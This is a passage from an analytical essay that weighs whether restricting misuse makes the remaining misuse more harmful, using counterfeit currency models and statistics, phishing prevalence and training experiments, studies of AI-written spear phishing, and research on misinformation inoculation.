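Counterfeit money is a fairly clean test of the scarcity argument because the damage from each successful fake hardly varies. A shop that accepts a fake $20 note can lose $20, however careless its staff have become, and no central bank will refund the loss. Harm per misuse can therefore change much only through the chance that a fake is accepted. Police and central banks also count fakes every year, and economists have modelled how counterfeiters and the public respond to each other.

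### How counterfeiters and recipients respond to each other

In Quercioli and Smith's 2015 model, counterfeiters decide whether to go into business and how good to make their fakes. Everyone else receives notes, decides how carefully to check them, and later spends them, so someone who misses a fake may pass it on without knowing.

A recipient loses money only if someone hands them a fake, they miss it, and the next person (or a bank) catches it. Let κ be the counterfeiting rate, meaning the share of notes offered in transactions that are fake. Let v be the share of fakes that recipients notice, δ the chance that somebody catches a fake at the next transaction, and Δ the value of the note. The recipient chooses the effort e that minimises

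e + κ(1 − v)δΔ.

Effort raises v but takes time. When fakes become rarer, κ falls, and so does the benefit of looking closely. Recipients also look less closely when other people do, because a fake that nobody else will notice can be spent like a real note. Unlike the ideal observer described earlier, these recipients never reject a genuine note, so the only drawback of vigilance is the effort.

A counterfeiter who makes x notes earns

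f(v)xΔ − c(q) − ℓ,

where f(v) is the fraction of the fakes that gets into circulation, c(q) is the cost of making fakes of quality q, and ℓ is the expected legal penalty. Better fakes cost more, but recipients notice fewer of them. New counterfeiters keep entering while there is a profit to be made, so in equilibrium the profit is zero.

If the government raises the penalty, counterfeiters who were breaking even start to lose money, and some give up. As fakes become rarer, recipients check less, and the remaining counterfeiters pass a larger share of their notes. Counterfeiters stop leaving when this extra revenue covers the extra penalty. In Theorem 2(a), Quercioli and Smith prove that a higher penalty lowers the effort people put into checking, the share of fakes they notice, and the counterfeiting rate.

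The modest version of the scarcity argument therefore holds in this model whenever a government raises penalties. The theorem does not settle whether the strong version holds, because higher penalties reduce the number of fakes but make each one more likely to get through.

A larger police presence similarly "crowds out" checking by recipients, according to a footnote in the 2015 paper. The abstract of the 2006 version made a stronger claim, that law enforcement could "have perverse consequences, ignoring the market response". The last four words probably mean leaving out how counterfeiters react, which would be an important qualification. Quercioli and Smith later concluded, with that reaction included, that a greater penalty displaces checking but still deters counterfeiting.

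### A worked example

Quercioli and Smith also give a special case that can be solved by hand. There are no police, making a fake of quality q costs q^A, and noticing a share v of fakes takes effort q × v^B. I set A = B = 2 and assume each counterfeiter makes two notes worth 20 each. I also assume a quarter of notes go to a bank at the next transaction and banks catch 80% of fakes, so the share of fakes caught at that transaction is δ = 0.2 + 0.75v. I chose these numbers for illustration, and they are not estimates.

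The counterfeiters' choices (zero profit and the most profitable quality) give

v = 0.8 × (1 − ℓ/40) and q² = 0.4 × (20 − ℓ/2).

Recipients add effort until a little more would cost as much as it saves, which gives

κ = 2qv / (20δ).

With a penalty of 10, v is 0.6, q is about 2.45 and δ is 0.65, so the counterfeiting rate is 2 × 2.45 × 0.6 / 13, or about 0.226. If the penalty doubles to 20, v falls to 0.4, q to 2 and δ to 0.5, and the counterfeiting rate falls to 0.160.

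| | Penalty 5 | Penalty 10 | Penalty 20 | Penalty 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeiting rate | 0.255 | 0.226 | 0.160 | 0.081 |
| Share of fakes missed | 30% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Fakes accepted per transaction | 0.077 | 0.090 | 0.096 | 0.065 |
| Checking effort | 1.30 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Expected loss | 1.11 | 1.18 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| Effort plus expected loss | 2.41 | 2.06 | 1.28 | 0.51 |

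Doubling the penalty from 10 to 20 cuts the counterfeiting rate by 29%, but the share of fakes that recipients miss rises by half, so they accept about 6% more fakes than before. If every accepted fake counted as one unit of harm, this would be a case of the strong version.

But the same fake can change hands several times, and only the last holder loses money. When people check less, a fake circulates for longer before anyone catches it, so the number of times fakes are accepted overstates the damage. The public's expected losses fall by 18%, from 1.18 to 0.96 per transaction. People also spend much less effort on checking, and losses and effort combined fall by 38%.

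When penalties start out low, however, doubling the penalty from 5 to 10 raises the public's losses by about 6%, so the strong version of the claim holds for money lost. Recipients are still better off overall, because the effort they save is worth more to them than the extra money they lose. Someone who kept checking as hard as before would already have a lower expected loss, since fakes are now rarer and cruder and other people check less. Recipients check less because that leaves them even better off.

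A counterfeiting rate of 23% is unrealistically high, since the real American rate is about one note in 10,000. This doesn't affect the comparison, because making every check 2,000 times cheaper would lower the rate to about one in 9,000 and leave all the percentage changes the same. The other parameters do affect it, and nobody has estimated them for a real currency in a way that would settle whether losses rise or fall.

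Official statistics count only the fakes that somebody finds, so they exaggerate the decline in counterfeiting if people become less careful. In the example, when the penalty rises from 10 to 20, the counterfeiting rate falls by 29%, but the number of fakes found per transaction (δκ) falls by 46%.

### Notes that are harder to copy and easier to check

A counterfeiter faces the same legal penalty whether the fakes are crude or excellent, but better security features make good fakes more expensive to produce and any fake easier to spot.

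Theorem 2(b) covers the second effect. Quercioli and Smith conclude that when checking becomes easier, people put less effort into it but notice a larger share of fakes, and the counterfeiting rate falls. So protection does not necessarily fall when effort does. For example, a cashier who glances at a hologram for half a second may catch more fakes than one who spent five seconds studying the portrait.

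We can see this in the worked example by keeping the penalty at 10 and changing the effort needed from q × v² to ⅔ × q × v³, so that any level of accuracy takes less effort. Effort falls from 0.88 to 0.37, but recipients still miss a smaller share of fakes, 36% instead of 40%. The counterfeiting rate falls from 0.226 to 0.125, and they accept about half as many fakes.

The effect depends partly on how the cost of checking falls. If every check costs half as much, checking effort and the counterfeiting rate both halve, but recipients still miss 40% of fakes, so each fake is no more likely to get through than before. Making quality four times as expensive for counterfeiters has exactly the same result. Whether a restriction raises the harm per misuse therefore depends on how it changes the remaining attacks, as well as on how many it prevents.

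Models differ on how easier checking affects counterfeiting. Fung and Shao (2011), in *Counterfeit Quality and Verification in a Monetary Exchange*, found that counterfeiting tends to fall when checking becomes more expensive. Sellers in their model can stay out of the market, and when checking costs more, they enter only if a larger share of buyers use genuine money. A corner shop can't easily stay out of the market, though it can refuse large notes.

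Canada provides a striking example of what better notes can do. Between 1970 and 1976 it replaced its notes, one denomination at a time, with multicoloured designs. Quercioli and Smith report how far the passed rate, which is the number of fakes found in circulation relative to genuine notes, fell from its peak for each denomination:

| Note | Coloured version introduced | Peak year | Fall in passed rate |
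|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | December 1972 | 1973 | 99% |
| $10 | November 1971 | 1971 | 99% |
| $20 | June 1970 | 1970 | 99% |
| $50 | May 1975 | 1975 | 98% |
| $100 | May 1976 | 1976 | 93% |

Measuring from a peak year exaggerates a fall, since an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a better one. But the same thing happened to five denominations at five different times, so coincidence is unlikely. People may also have become less likely to notice fakes. In the worked example, banks would still catch some even if nobody else looked, so δ could fall from 0.65 to no lower than 0.2. A 99% fall in the fakes found would then still mean a fall of about 97% in the fakes circulating.

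Quercioli and Smith attribute the fall partly to the cost of copying the new notes, which required a rare colour-printing technology, and partly to how easy colour is to see. They call the effect temporary. The fall also seems to have been temporary for the plastic (polymer) notes that Canada introduced from 2011. Central Banking's *Counterfeiting rate 'extremely low' for Canadian polymer notes* reports a rate of only 0.56 fakes per million when polymer made up 75% of the notes in circulation. The Bank of Canada's *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian bank notes* show that detected fakes of the first polymer series rose from about 6,500 in 2016 to 28,000 in 2019.

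In the 1990s, scanners and colour printers made counterfeiting much cheaper in the United States, the reverse of a restriction. According to Quercioli and Smith, digitally produced notes rose from 14% of the fake $20 notes found in circulation in 1995 to 88% in 1998, excluding Colombian counterfeits. In those years, the number of fakes seized for each one passed fell by about 80% for $5, $10 and $20 notes. Over the longer run, the fraction of counterfeit money that got into circulation rose from roughly 10% to 80%, and the passed rate rose by 75% after 1970.

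In the model, people check notes more carefully when counterfeiting becomes cheaper, but the fakes also improve, and recipients can end up catching a smaller share of them. On a simple reading of the scarcity argument, the extra care should have meant that a smaller share of fakes got through. The American figures fit the model, although they don't measure vigilance alone. Home printing would by itself reduce seizures, because someone who prints a few notes at home has no large stockpile for the police to find.

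### Do people check less when fakes are rare?

The model assumes that recipients respond to the counterfeiting rate. Real recipients may not know this rate, and at a few notes per million, it is too low for most people to learn from experience.

The 2021 experiment mentioned earlier tested whether expectations affect how people judge banknotes. Van der Horst and colleagues, a team in the Netherlands that included a researcher at the Dutch central bank, showed 422 people pictures of euro notes for one second each and asked whether each note was genuine. Before each of three rounds, they told participants that a third, half or two thirds of the notes would be fake. The true share was always half, so any difference between rounds came from what people expected.

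People caught more fakes when they expected more of them, but they also rejected more genuine notes. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell fake notes from genuine ones, did not clearly change (p = 0.119), and the evidence for a change in how readily they called a note fake was weak (p = 0.088). In a second experiment, 66 psychology students could look at each note for as long as they liked. Distrust again helped them catch fakes, and this time it also improved their sensitivity. Distrust may therefore make people look more carefully when they have time, but mostly make them more suspicious of all notes when they get only a glance.

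These results support the direction of the effect but are weak evidence of its size at a real till. The lowest rate participants were told to expect was one fake in three, while the real rate for the euro is closer to one in 70,000. People at a till may also not check at all. Van der Horst and colleagues cite a Dutch survey in which people gave the rarity of fakes as an important reason for not checking.

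The public may also have little vigilance to lose. The 422 participants had an average sensitivity of only 0.39 on notes without added design, and those who had handled cash at work did no better. Van der Horst and colleagues report that 69% of the Dutch public know that euro notes have a watermark, but only 6% know what it shows. If people at a till already miss 80% of fakes, they would accept only a quarter more fakes if they stopped checking altogether.

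Surveys that followed the same population as counterfeiting declined would be better evidence, and Canada comes closest to having them. The Bank of Canada has surveyed the public since 2004, first through its *Bank Note Confidence Index* (2018) and since autumn 2019 through its *Bank Note Confidence Survey*. In the latest results, about three quarters of respondents thought they were unlikely to receive a fake or have their cash refused as counterfeit, while slightly more than half thought counterfeiting was a problem in Canada. The published figures measure confidence and don't show how often people check their notes.

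There is better evidence that shops react when counterfeiting increases. The Bank of Canada's *Affidavit regarding the prevalence and impact of counterfeiting in Canada* (2025) describes a large operation in Windsor, Ontario, that put 70,000 fake $100 notes into circulation starting in July 2001. At its height, there were about four fakes for every 10,000 genuine $100 notes. Soon after the media began reporting on the operation, about 15% of retailers between Windsor and Montréal put up signs refusing $50 or $100 notes. After another outbreak in 2008, 7% of retailers in Toronto and 8% in Montréal put up such signs.

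These shops were responding to news more than to their own experience, since four in 10,000 is still too rare for most cashiers to notice. Refusing large notes is also a crude precaution. In Menu Magazine's *The Ledger* (2026), Anna Hardy of the Bank of Canada advises against it because it may give shopkeepers a false sense of security. She says the most common mistake is to check only $50 and $100 notes, and that counterfeiters often use fives and twenties for that reason.

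American data support the idea that people neglect small notes. Commercial banks send damaged and surplus notes to the Federal Reserve, which finds fakes that everyone else has missed. Quercioli and Smith found that these missed fakes became less common, relative to all fakes found, as the value of the note rose from $1 to $50. Fakes of small notes are usually the crudest and should be the easiest to catch, so people probably miss them because they hardly look. This shows that vigilance depends on what people stand to lose, but the data compare different notes and don't show whether people relaxed as fakes became rarer.

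### Recent counterfeiting rates

Counterfeiting in Canada has fallen far enough that any loss of vigilance would matter. According to Fung and Shao, detected fakes rose from well below 100 per million genuine notes for most of the 1990s to almost 500 per million in 2004, then fell back to their pre-2000 level. The rate was 36 per million in 2014, and the Bank of Canada puts it at 9 per million in 2024, against a target of no more than 30.

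The number of counterfeit notes passed into circulation in Canada has since risen, from 22,478 in 2024 to 42,204 in 2025, according to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police's (RCMP) *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian currency*. If the number of genuine notes stayed about the same, the 2025 figure is roughly 17 counterfeits per million genuine notes. An RCMP spokesperson said in CCentral's *Counterfeit currency indicates a national trend* (2026) that the increase appeared to be continuing that year.

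Britain had a similar rebound. The number of fakes detected there was 99,000 in 2024, the lowest in more than 30 years (Retra, 2026). It doubled to about 200,000 in 2025, which is still only around 40 per million genuine notes, based on figures in *UK counterfeit banknotes hit highest level in years* (Dabo, 2026).

Complacency may not explain these rebounds, since fakes were about as rare in the euro area and became rarer still. The ECB's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) reports 444,000 fakes withdrawn in 2025, 20% fewer than the year before. The rate fell from 18 per million in 2024 to 14 in 2025, reversing the climb since 2021 that Mitchell describes in *Euro Counterfeits Go into Reverse*. The RCMP spokesperson linked the increases in several countries to better printing technology and new methods, which could produce a rebound without anyone becoming less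 careful.

Even if complacency caused all of Canada's increase, the total so far would not support the strong version of the claim. People still passed about a third fewer fakes in 2025 than in 2014, and the estimated rate was less than a twentieth of its 2004 peak.

The Canadian figures also provide an indirect test of whether people became less careful. In Quercioli and Smith's model, if higher penalties make fakes rarer and people check less as a result, police should seize fewer fakes for each one passed into circulation. If notes have become easier to check, police should seize more. Canadian police seized about 0.2 fakes for each one passed in 2014, 2.1 in 2024 and 3.7 in 2025. This looks more like the effect of better notes than of less checking, although one large police raid can change the ratio for a whole year.

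## Do better phishing filters make the remaining phishing more dangerous?

Canada's counterfeiting figures are only indirect evidence of how carefully people check their banknotes. With email, researchers can set the share of messages that are attacks and count the attacks people miss. Phishing emails pose as messages from a bank, an employer or a colleague to get the reader to click a link, open an attachment or reveal a password. Email filters restrict attackers' capability by making it harder to reach victims.

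Sawyer and Hancock tested whether people become less vigilant when fewer of their emails are attacks. Each participant handled 300 emails in a simulated clerical job involving sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, and they were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. Sawyer and Hancock base their "prevalence paradox" about filters on this result.

The experiment had 33 participants, all students, according to Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019), a blog post from a company that sells anti-phishing training. Those in the 1% condition saw only three attacks each. If the three groups were the same size, the 1% group faced 33 attacks in total, and chance alone could easily put the observed success rate 17 percentage points above or below a true rate of 50%.

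To test the strong version of the scarcity argument, we need to compare the number of successful attacks per 1,000 emails:

| Attack rate | Attacks per participant | Attacks per 1,000 emails | Success rate that gives 10 successes per 1,000 emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 10 | 100% |
| 5% | 15 | 50 | 20% |
| 20% | 60 | 200 | 5% |

If 1% of emails were phishing and every attack succeeded, there would be ten successes per 1,000 emails. At 20%, there would be 200 attacks, and participants would have had to stop more than 95% of them for fewer than ten to succeed. If only half the attacks succeeded at 1%, participants at 20% would have had to stop more than 97.5% to have fewer successes. People are probably not that good at spotting phishing. *So Many Phish, So Little Time* (Sarno and Neider, 2021) reports three experiments in which participants detected phishing at close to chance levels.

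A small fall in the attack rate could leave people missing more attacks than a large one would. Sawyer and Hancock describe the loss of accuracy as logarithmic, so each halving of the attack rate lowers accuracy by about the same amount. If people missed 10% of attacks at an attack rate of 20%, and 15 percentage points more each time the attack rate halved, they would miss 20 attacks per 1,000 emails at a rate of 20%, 25 at 10%, 20 at 5% and about 14 at 2.5%. Only the first halving increases the total, because the miss rate has to more than double to outweigh a halving of attacks, and a fixed increase can do that only while the miss rate is low.

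Kaspersky also reports the researchers' suggestion that criminals might deliberately send malware less often to exploit the effect. But an attacker who sends half as many emails has to more than double the success rate to gain anything. Each attacker also sends only a small part of the phishing that most people receive, so one attacker sending less would hardly change the base rate.

### Do other experiments find the same effect?

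In a master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, Wei (2023) tried to replicate the result with real emails, and more of them. Wei randomly assigned participants to phishing rates of 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% and found no significant difference in sensitivity, decision threshold or miss rate.

This doesn't show that rarity has no effect. For the same number of emails, participants in the 1% condition see a twentieth as much phishing as those in the 20% condition, so the miss rate is least certain in the condition that matters most to the scarcity argument. To measure a miss rate of around 50% to within five percentage points, researchers need nearly 400 attacks. At three attacks per person, that means about 130 people in the 1% condition alone, and more if some people are much better at spotting phishing than others.

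The tasks differed too. Wei asked people to pick out phishing emails, while Sawyer and Hancock included the attacks in a job that participants had to do. People may keep looking for something they have been told to find, however rare it is. This can explain only part of the difference, because participants in visual-search experiments also know what they are looking for and still miss more of it when it is rare. Wei's emails may also have been harder to judge, which would leave less room for the miss rate to rise. Wei notes that the thesis did not account for participants' fluency in English.

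Sarno and Neider did find that rarity reduced sensitivity, meaning that their participants became worse at telling phishing from legitimate email when phishing was less common. The review of visual-search experiments described earlier found mainly a change in thresholds. This difference affects which remedies could work, because a warning might lower a threshold that has drifted too high but would not teach people to recognise a fake.

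Singh, Aggarwal and Gonzalez (2024), in *Does Penalty Help People Learn to Detect Phishing Emails?*, increased people's exposure to phishing, whereas filters reduce it. They compared two experiments with 593 participants in total, each of whom sorted 40 training emails. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of these were phishing. They tested participants before and after the training, and in one experiment they also deducted a point for each mistake.

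After training, people who had seen 50% or 75% phishing were more willing to call an email phishing, while those who had seen 25% were slightly less willing. People in the two groups with more phishing also became more confident in their answers. Neither the training rate (p = 0.284) nor penalties had a significant effect on sensitivity, the ability to tell phishing from genuine email. Some of the vigilance that people lose when phishing becomes rare may therefore be general suspicion rather than skill at detecting it. Losing that suspicion would let more attacks succeed, but people would also discard fewer genuine messages.

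All these experiments lasted for one task or a few, whereas people get used to their own inboxes over years. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*, a review, cites a finding closer to ordinary life. Redmiles and others found that social media users in countries where spam was more common were 59% less likely to click on it than users in countries where it was less common. Users in the countries with less spam were therefore about 2.4 times as likely to click, so they would click less in total only if they received less than about 40% as much spam. Countries differ in many other ways, and people who see a lot of spam may see cruder spam, so exposure may account for only part of the gap.

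### Does exposure make employees more careful?

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show anyone who clicks the link a page explaining the mistake. This is called embedded training. If encountering phishing at work makes people more vigilant, those who receive this training should click on fewer links in later attacks.

Phishing training had only a small effect in its largest controlled test at a hospital system. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health about one fake phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. They randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked. Training reduced the failure rate by 1.7 percentage points, according to Witts in *Phishing Training Falls Short*.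 Ho and colleagues also found no significant relationship between how recently employees had completed their annual security course and how likely they were to click.

One reason is that employees hardly looked at the material. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees formally completed fewer than a quarter of them. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later lure, but Ho and colleagues note that people who finish such a lesson may be more careful anyway. They also describe an earlier trial at another large organisation, where employees who received embedded training did worse than those who received none. In a smaller follow-up, training helped a little, but no more than emails warning employees of the consequences of failing again, so training may help mainly by reminding employees that phishing exists.

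*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports a similar test at an American financial technology company. Rozema and Davis assigned 12,511 employees to a lecture, a lecture with interactive exercises, or no training, and then sent each one a fake phishing email. Trained employees clicked 10.5% of the time and untrained employees 9.8%, a difference that was not significant.

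Click rates depended much more on how convincing the email was. The company's security staff rated each lure on a scale from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, based on how many warning signs it contained and how well it fitted the recipient's work. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy lures, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones. In San Diego the range was even wider, from 1–2% for the most banal lures to 30% for the most successful. So if a company's click rate rises after it installs a better filter, it can't tell from that alone whether its staff have become less careful or the lures have become more convincing.

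Only 462 of the 12,511 employees studied at the financial company were untrained, so the result is less decisive than the total suggests. By my calculation, it is compatible with anything from training cutting the click rate by about two percentage points to raising it by more than three, a range that includes the San Diego reduction of 1.7 points. Training also looked nine to ten points more effective on hard lures than on easy ones. Rozema and Davis do not count the overall pattern as significant, although its p-value of 0.014 is below the usual cut-off of 0.05. If hard lures were spread evenly, only about 170 untrained employees received one, so the pattern could still be due to chance.

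Falling for a simulated phishing email doesn't seem to teach people much either. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 campaigns covering 19,341 staff at a large American university between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked in one campaign clicked in their next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who hadn't. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people. After allowing for those differences, they estimate that clicking and then receiving a lesson made another click 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely. They suggest that people may become bolder when a mistake has no consequences. Lessons that appealed to emotion or urged people to report suspicious emails largely removed the effect.

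I think a filter that removed most phishing would probably leave people in ordinary offices about as vigilant as before, so the paradox would hardly matter there in practice. One might infer this from the training studies, because if extra exposure barely helps, losing exposure should do little harm. But the studies are weaker evidence for this than they seem.

The main problem with these studies is that they mostly varied the teaching and kept the exposure the same. Every group in San Diego, including the control group, received fake phishing emails. At the financial company, the closest thing to extra exposure was a set of interactive exercises that used samples from a library of about 20 phishing templates. Employees who did the exercises clicked 10.4% of the time, compared with 10.6% for those who only had the lecture. That difference is negligible, but it comes from a single training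 course.

The exposure was also small, since one fake email a month adds little to whatever real phishing employees already see. Its effect is therefore weak evidence about people who almost never see any. People might need only an occasional attack to stay alert, in which case more attacks would not help, but seeing none could still do harm.

People may learn things from real phishing attacks that they don't learn from simulated ones. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* concludes from several studies that harmful experiences with phishing greatly reduce people's susceptibility, while harmless ones do not. An employee who once lost a month's salary to a scam probably reads emails differently from one who had to look at a training page. If so, a good filter that prevents such losses also prevents the experiences people learn more from.

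A difference of 1.7 percentage points matters because only about 10% of recipients failed in a typical San Diego simulation. If losing some source of vigilance raised that to 11.7%, successful attacks would increase by 17%. But a filter would only have to remove about 15% of the phishing emails to offset that increase.

The university data also suggest a rough upper limit on the harm. Staff opened about 35% of the fake emails in campaigns that tracked opening, and clicked on about 12% across all campaigns. If everyone who opened a phishing email also clicked, there would be about 2.8 times as many clicks. A filter that removed more than two thirds of phishing would still reduce total clicks. The limit is rough because tracking misses some opened emails and people who felt safer might open more of them.

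### AI-written phishing

Phishing can also become more dangerous because the emails become more convincing. Attackers used to have to choose between sending the same crude message to thousands of people and spending time on a tailored one, known as spear phishing. Language models have made tailored messages quick to write.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment on personalised phishing with 7,700 people. The system took an email address, searched the web for information about its owner and had a language model write a message based on what it found. According to the security company Phishing Tackle, personalised messages got nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones and cost about three US cents each. At that price, an attacker could write to all 7,700 people for around $230.

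A smaller experiment found an even larger gap. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, divided 101 participants into four groups. The click rate was 12% for control emails, 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails with some human help. With about 25 people per group, the experiment can't rule out a sizeable difference between AI and the experts, but both clearly drew many more clicks than the control emails.

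More personal detail can help the attacker, but it doesn't always. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge phishing emails about their own jobs, written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. The researchers gave the model more information in three steps, starting with the name of the workplace and ending with a colleague's name and a shared project. Each step raised the odds that a participant would choose to open the link by 28%, so the odds roughly doubled overall. But participants became suspicious when a detail was wrong or vague, or when the message came through a channel their workplace wouldn't use. They also knew the emails were fake and only said what they would do, so the study is better evidence about what makes an email convincing than about how many people would click.

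The effect of a better lure is much larger than any effect of rarity that researchers have measured reliably in email. A better lure also limits how much more harm phishing could do if people become less vigilant as it gets rarer. If 54% of people already click on a tailored email, the number of clicks could not double even if everyone stopped paying attention.

The selection effect can also look like the prevalence paradox when a filter catches easy-to-spot phishing emails more often than hard-to-spot ones. Suppose attackers send 900 easy emails and 100 hard ones, and people click at the rates that Rozema and Davis found, 7% and 15%. Without a filter, there are 78 clicks, a rate of 7.8%. If a filter stops 95% of the easy emails but only half of the hard ones, the remaining 95 emails get about 11 clicks. The click rate rises to 11% even though recipients are as careful as before and successful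 attacks have fallen by 86%.

The same reasoning applies to restrictions on the AI models that write the emails. If refusals forced attackers to return to generic messages, the experiment by Czybik and colleagues suggests that the click rate would fall by almost two thirds. Harm per misuse would then fall along with the number of good phishing emails, the opposite of what the scarcity argument implies. This assumes that attackers have no other model to use, but writing a plausible work email is not a demanding task for a language model.

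Tailored emails do weaken one protection that works even when most people are careless. When an attacker sends the same message to a whole office, a single report can alert the security team. In Rozema and Davis's study, 9.6% of recipients reported the fake email, and half of those reports came within 21 minutes. At that rate, if 50 people received the same message and decided independently, the chance of at least one report would be over 99%. If people reported half as often because phishing had become rare, the chance would still be 91%. But an email written for one person can be reported only by that person, so the same change would cut the chance of a report from 9.6% to 4.8%. Even with mass emails, the report may come too late. At the company, among campaigns that drew both a report and a click, the first report came before the first click only about half the time.

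One successful phishing email can also be enough, because a single stolen password sometimes gets an attacker into an organisation's systems. Suppose a filter cuts the phishing emails that reach a company from 1,000 a year to ten, and staff become less vigilant because they see so few, which doubles the emails' success rate from 10% to 20%. The expected number of successful attacks falls from 100 to two, but the chance of at least one is still 89%, compared with 65% if the success rate had stayed at 10%. The filter is well worth having in either case, but a company that needs to avoid every single breach can't rely on it alone.

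## Does exposure to false content protect people from it?

Zhang's case for releasing GPT-2 relied on the idea that Photoshop did little damage because everyone knew that photographs could be altered. People can learn this from a warning or from seeing fakes. The scarcity argument holds only if they learn mostly from fakes, because a restriction makes fakes rarer but doesn't stop anyone from giving warnings. Psychologists have tested both ways of learning, usually with false news headlines.

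### Warnings that work like vaccines

In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire proposed that hearing a weakened argument against a belief could protect the belief, much as a weakened virus protects the body. According to his inoculation theory, people who encounter a mild attack on their belief see that it might be challenged, so they have a reason to prepare. A refutation of the attack then gives them arguments they can use in reply.

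McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis (1961) tested this on beliefs that students had probably never had to defend, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Agreement averaged about 12.6 on a 15-point scale when the beliefs were not attacked, and 6.6 among unprepared students who read an essay attacking the belief. Reading arguments for the belief beforehand hardly helped (7.4), but reading weak objections together with refutations raised the average to 10.3, preventing about 60% of the drop. In a companion experiment, the protection extended to objections that the students had not seen refuted.

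Prebunking applies this idea to misinformation by warning people about a manipulation technique, often with a weakened example, before they meet it. In the online game *Bad News*, the player runs a fake news site and learns tricks such as impersonating experts and stirring up anger. Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019) had about 15,000 players rate posts before and after the game, and the players rated fake posts as less reliable afterwards. That test had no control group, but later randomised trials found effects in the same direction.

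Short videos reach more people than games. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, tested animations that each explained one technique, such as scapegoating. In six experiments with about 6,500 people, viewers became better at recognising the techniques. The researchers then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube and put one test question to about 22,600 users within a day. Recognition improved by only about 5%. The question tested whether users could spot a technique, which is easier to teach than knowing whether a news story is true.

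General advice can help with real headlines too. In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (Guess, Lerner and colleagues, 2020), tips for spotting false news improved people's ability to tell false headlines from mainstream ones by about 27% in the United States and 18% in a highly educated Indian sample, but had no effect in a mostly rural part of northern India.

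The protection fades fairly quickly. In *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (2021), Maertens and colleagues found that the effect of *Bad News* lasted at least three months if they kept testing the players, but faded within two months if they didn't. The tests themselves seem to have worked as boosters. In 2025 Maertens and colleagues reported five further experiments with nearly 12,000 people. The effects of written and video lessons could last a month, while those of games tended to fade faster. Boosters that refreshed people's memory of the lesson strengthened the effect. This partly supports the scarcity argument, since vigilance needs upkeep, but reminders were enough to maintain it without exposure to real propaganda.

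### Better judgement or more doubt?

Someone who becomes more doubtful of everything will reject more false headlines without getting better at telling them from true ones. A trial that measures only responses to false headlines would count this as success. In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) therefore measure sensitivity (how well people tell true from false) separately from the decision threshold (how readily they accept any headline as true). They also measure a third factor, the tendency to accept whatever fits one's own views.

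Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed trials of *Bad News* and a similar game. They found that players had become more inclined to call any item false, but no better at telling true news from false. Early trials were poorly suited to distinguishing these effects because they included few true items.

Supporters of prebunking have since answered with better data. Simchon and colleagues (2025), who include van der Linden, pooled 33 experiments with about 37,000 people and found that inoculation improved people's ability to tell true content from false without making them more doubtful overall. Leder and colleagues (2024) found that games worked better when players also practised on examples and learned whether they had judged them correctly. Such practice may help even without a game. *An Inductive Learning Intervention to Improve News Veracity Discernment* reports that studying examples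 of true and false headlines made people better at telling them apart, although the benefit was weaker in one of three experiments.

The pooled result makes it unlikely that prebunking only spreads doubt. But the benefits of prebunking come from lessons that point out what is wrong with an example, which people scrolling through a news feed rarely get.

### Mostly true and mostly false feeds

In the closest test of the scarcity argument for public belief, Orchinik (2024), *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation*, randomly gave people a largely true or largely false news feed without teaching them anything. People who saw mostly true headlines made more mistakes about the false ones, and made them faster. In mostly false feeds the reverse happened, and people were more likely to dismiss a true headline. *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to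 Misinformation* reports the same pattern in a second experiment with incentives.

Orchinik fitted a model in which people start with a hunch about whether a headline is true and then adjust it as they think. The feeds changed that hunch. Readers used to accurate news start close to "true", so a false headline has to look quite dubious before they reject it. These hunches also carried over when people moved to a different feed. If a restriction failed suddenly, people used to a clean feed would therefore stay trusting for a while after it filled with fakes.

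Orchinik's result supports the modest version of the argument, but a related experiment shows how hard it would be for the strong version to hold. Orchinik, Rand and Bhui (2024), in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, first showed each participant 16 headlines, of which four were false in the good feed and 12 in the bad one. To believe more false headlines in total than people in the bad feed, people in the good feed would have to believe them at more than three times the rate. If people in the bad feed believed even a third of their 12, people in the good feed could not believe more, because they saw only four.

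Some experiments do not find even the modest effect. In *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust and Fuels Overconfidence* (Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian, 2024), 2,735 Americans rated headlines of which 17%, 33%, 50%, 66% or 83% were false. The share of false headlines made no difference to how accurate people thought the headlines were, or to how well they told true from false. Each person rated about 18 headlines, so the number of false ones ranged from three to 15. If people believed 30% of the false headlines in either case, they would believe about one of the three and four or five of the 15.

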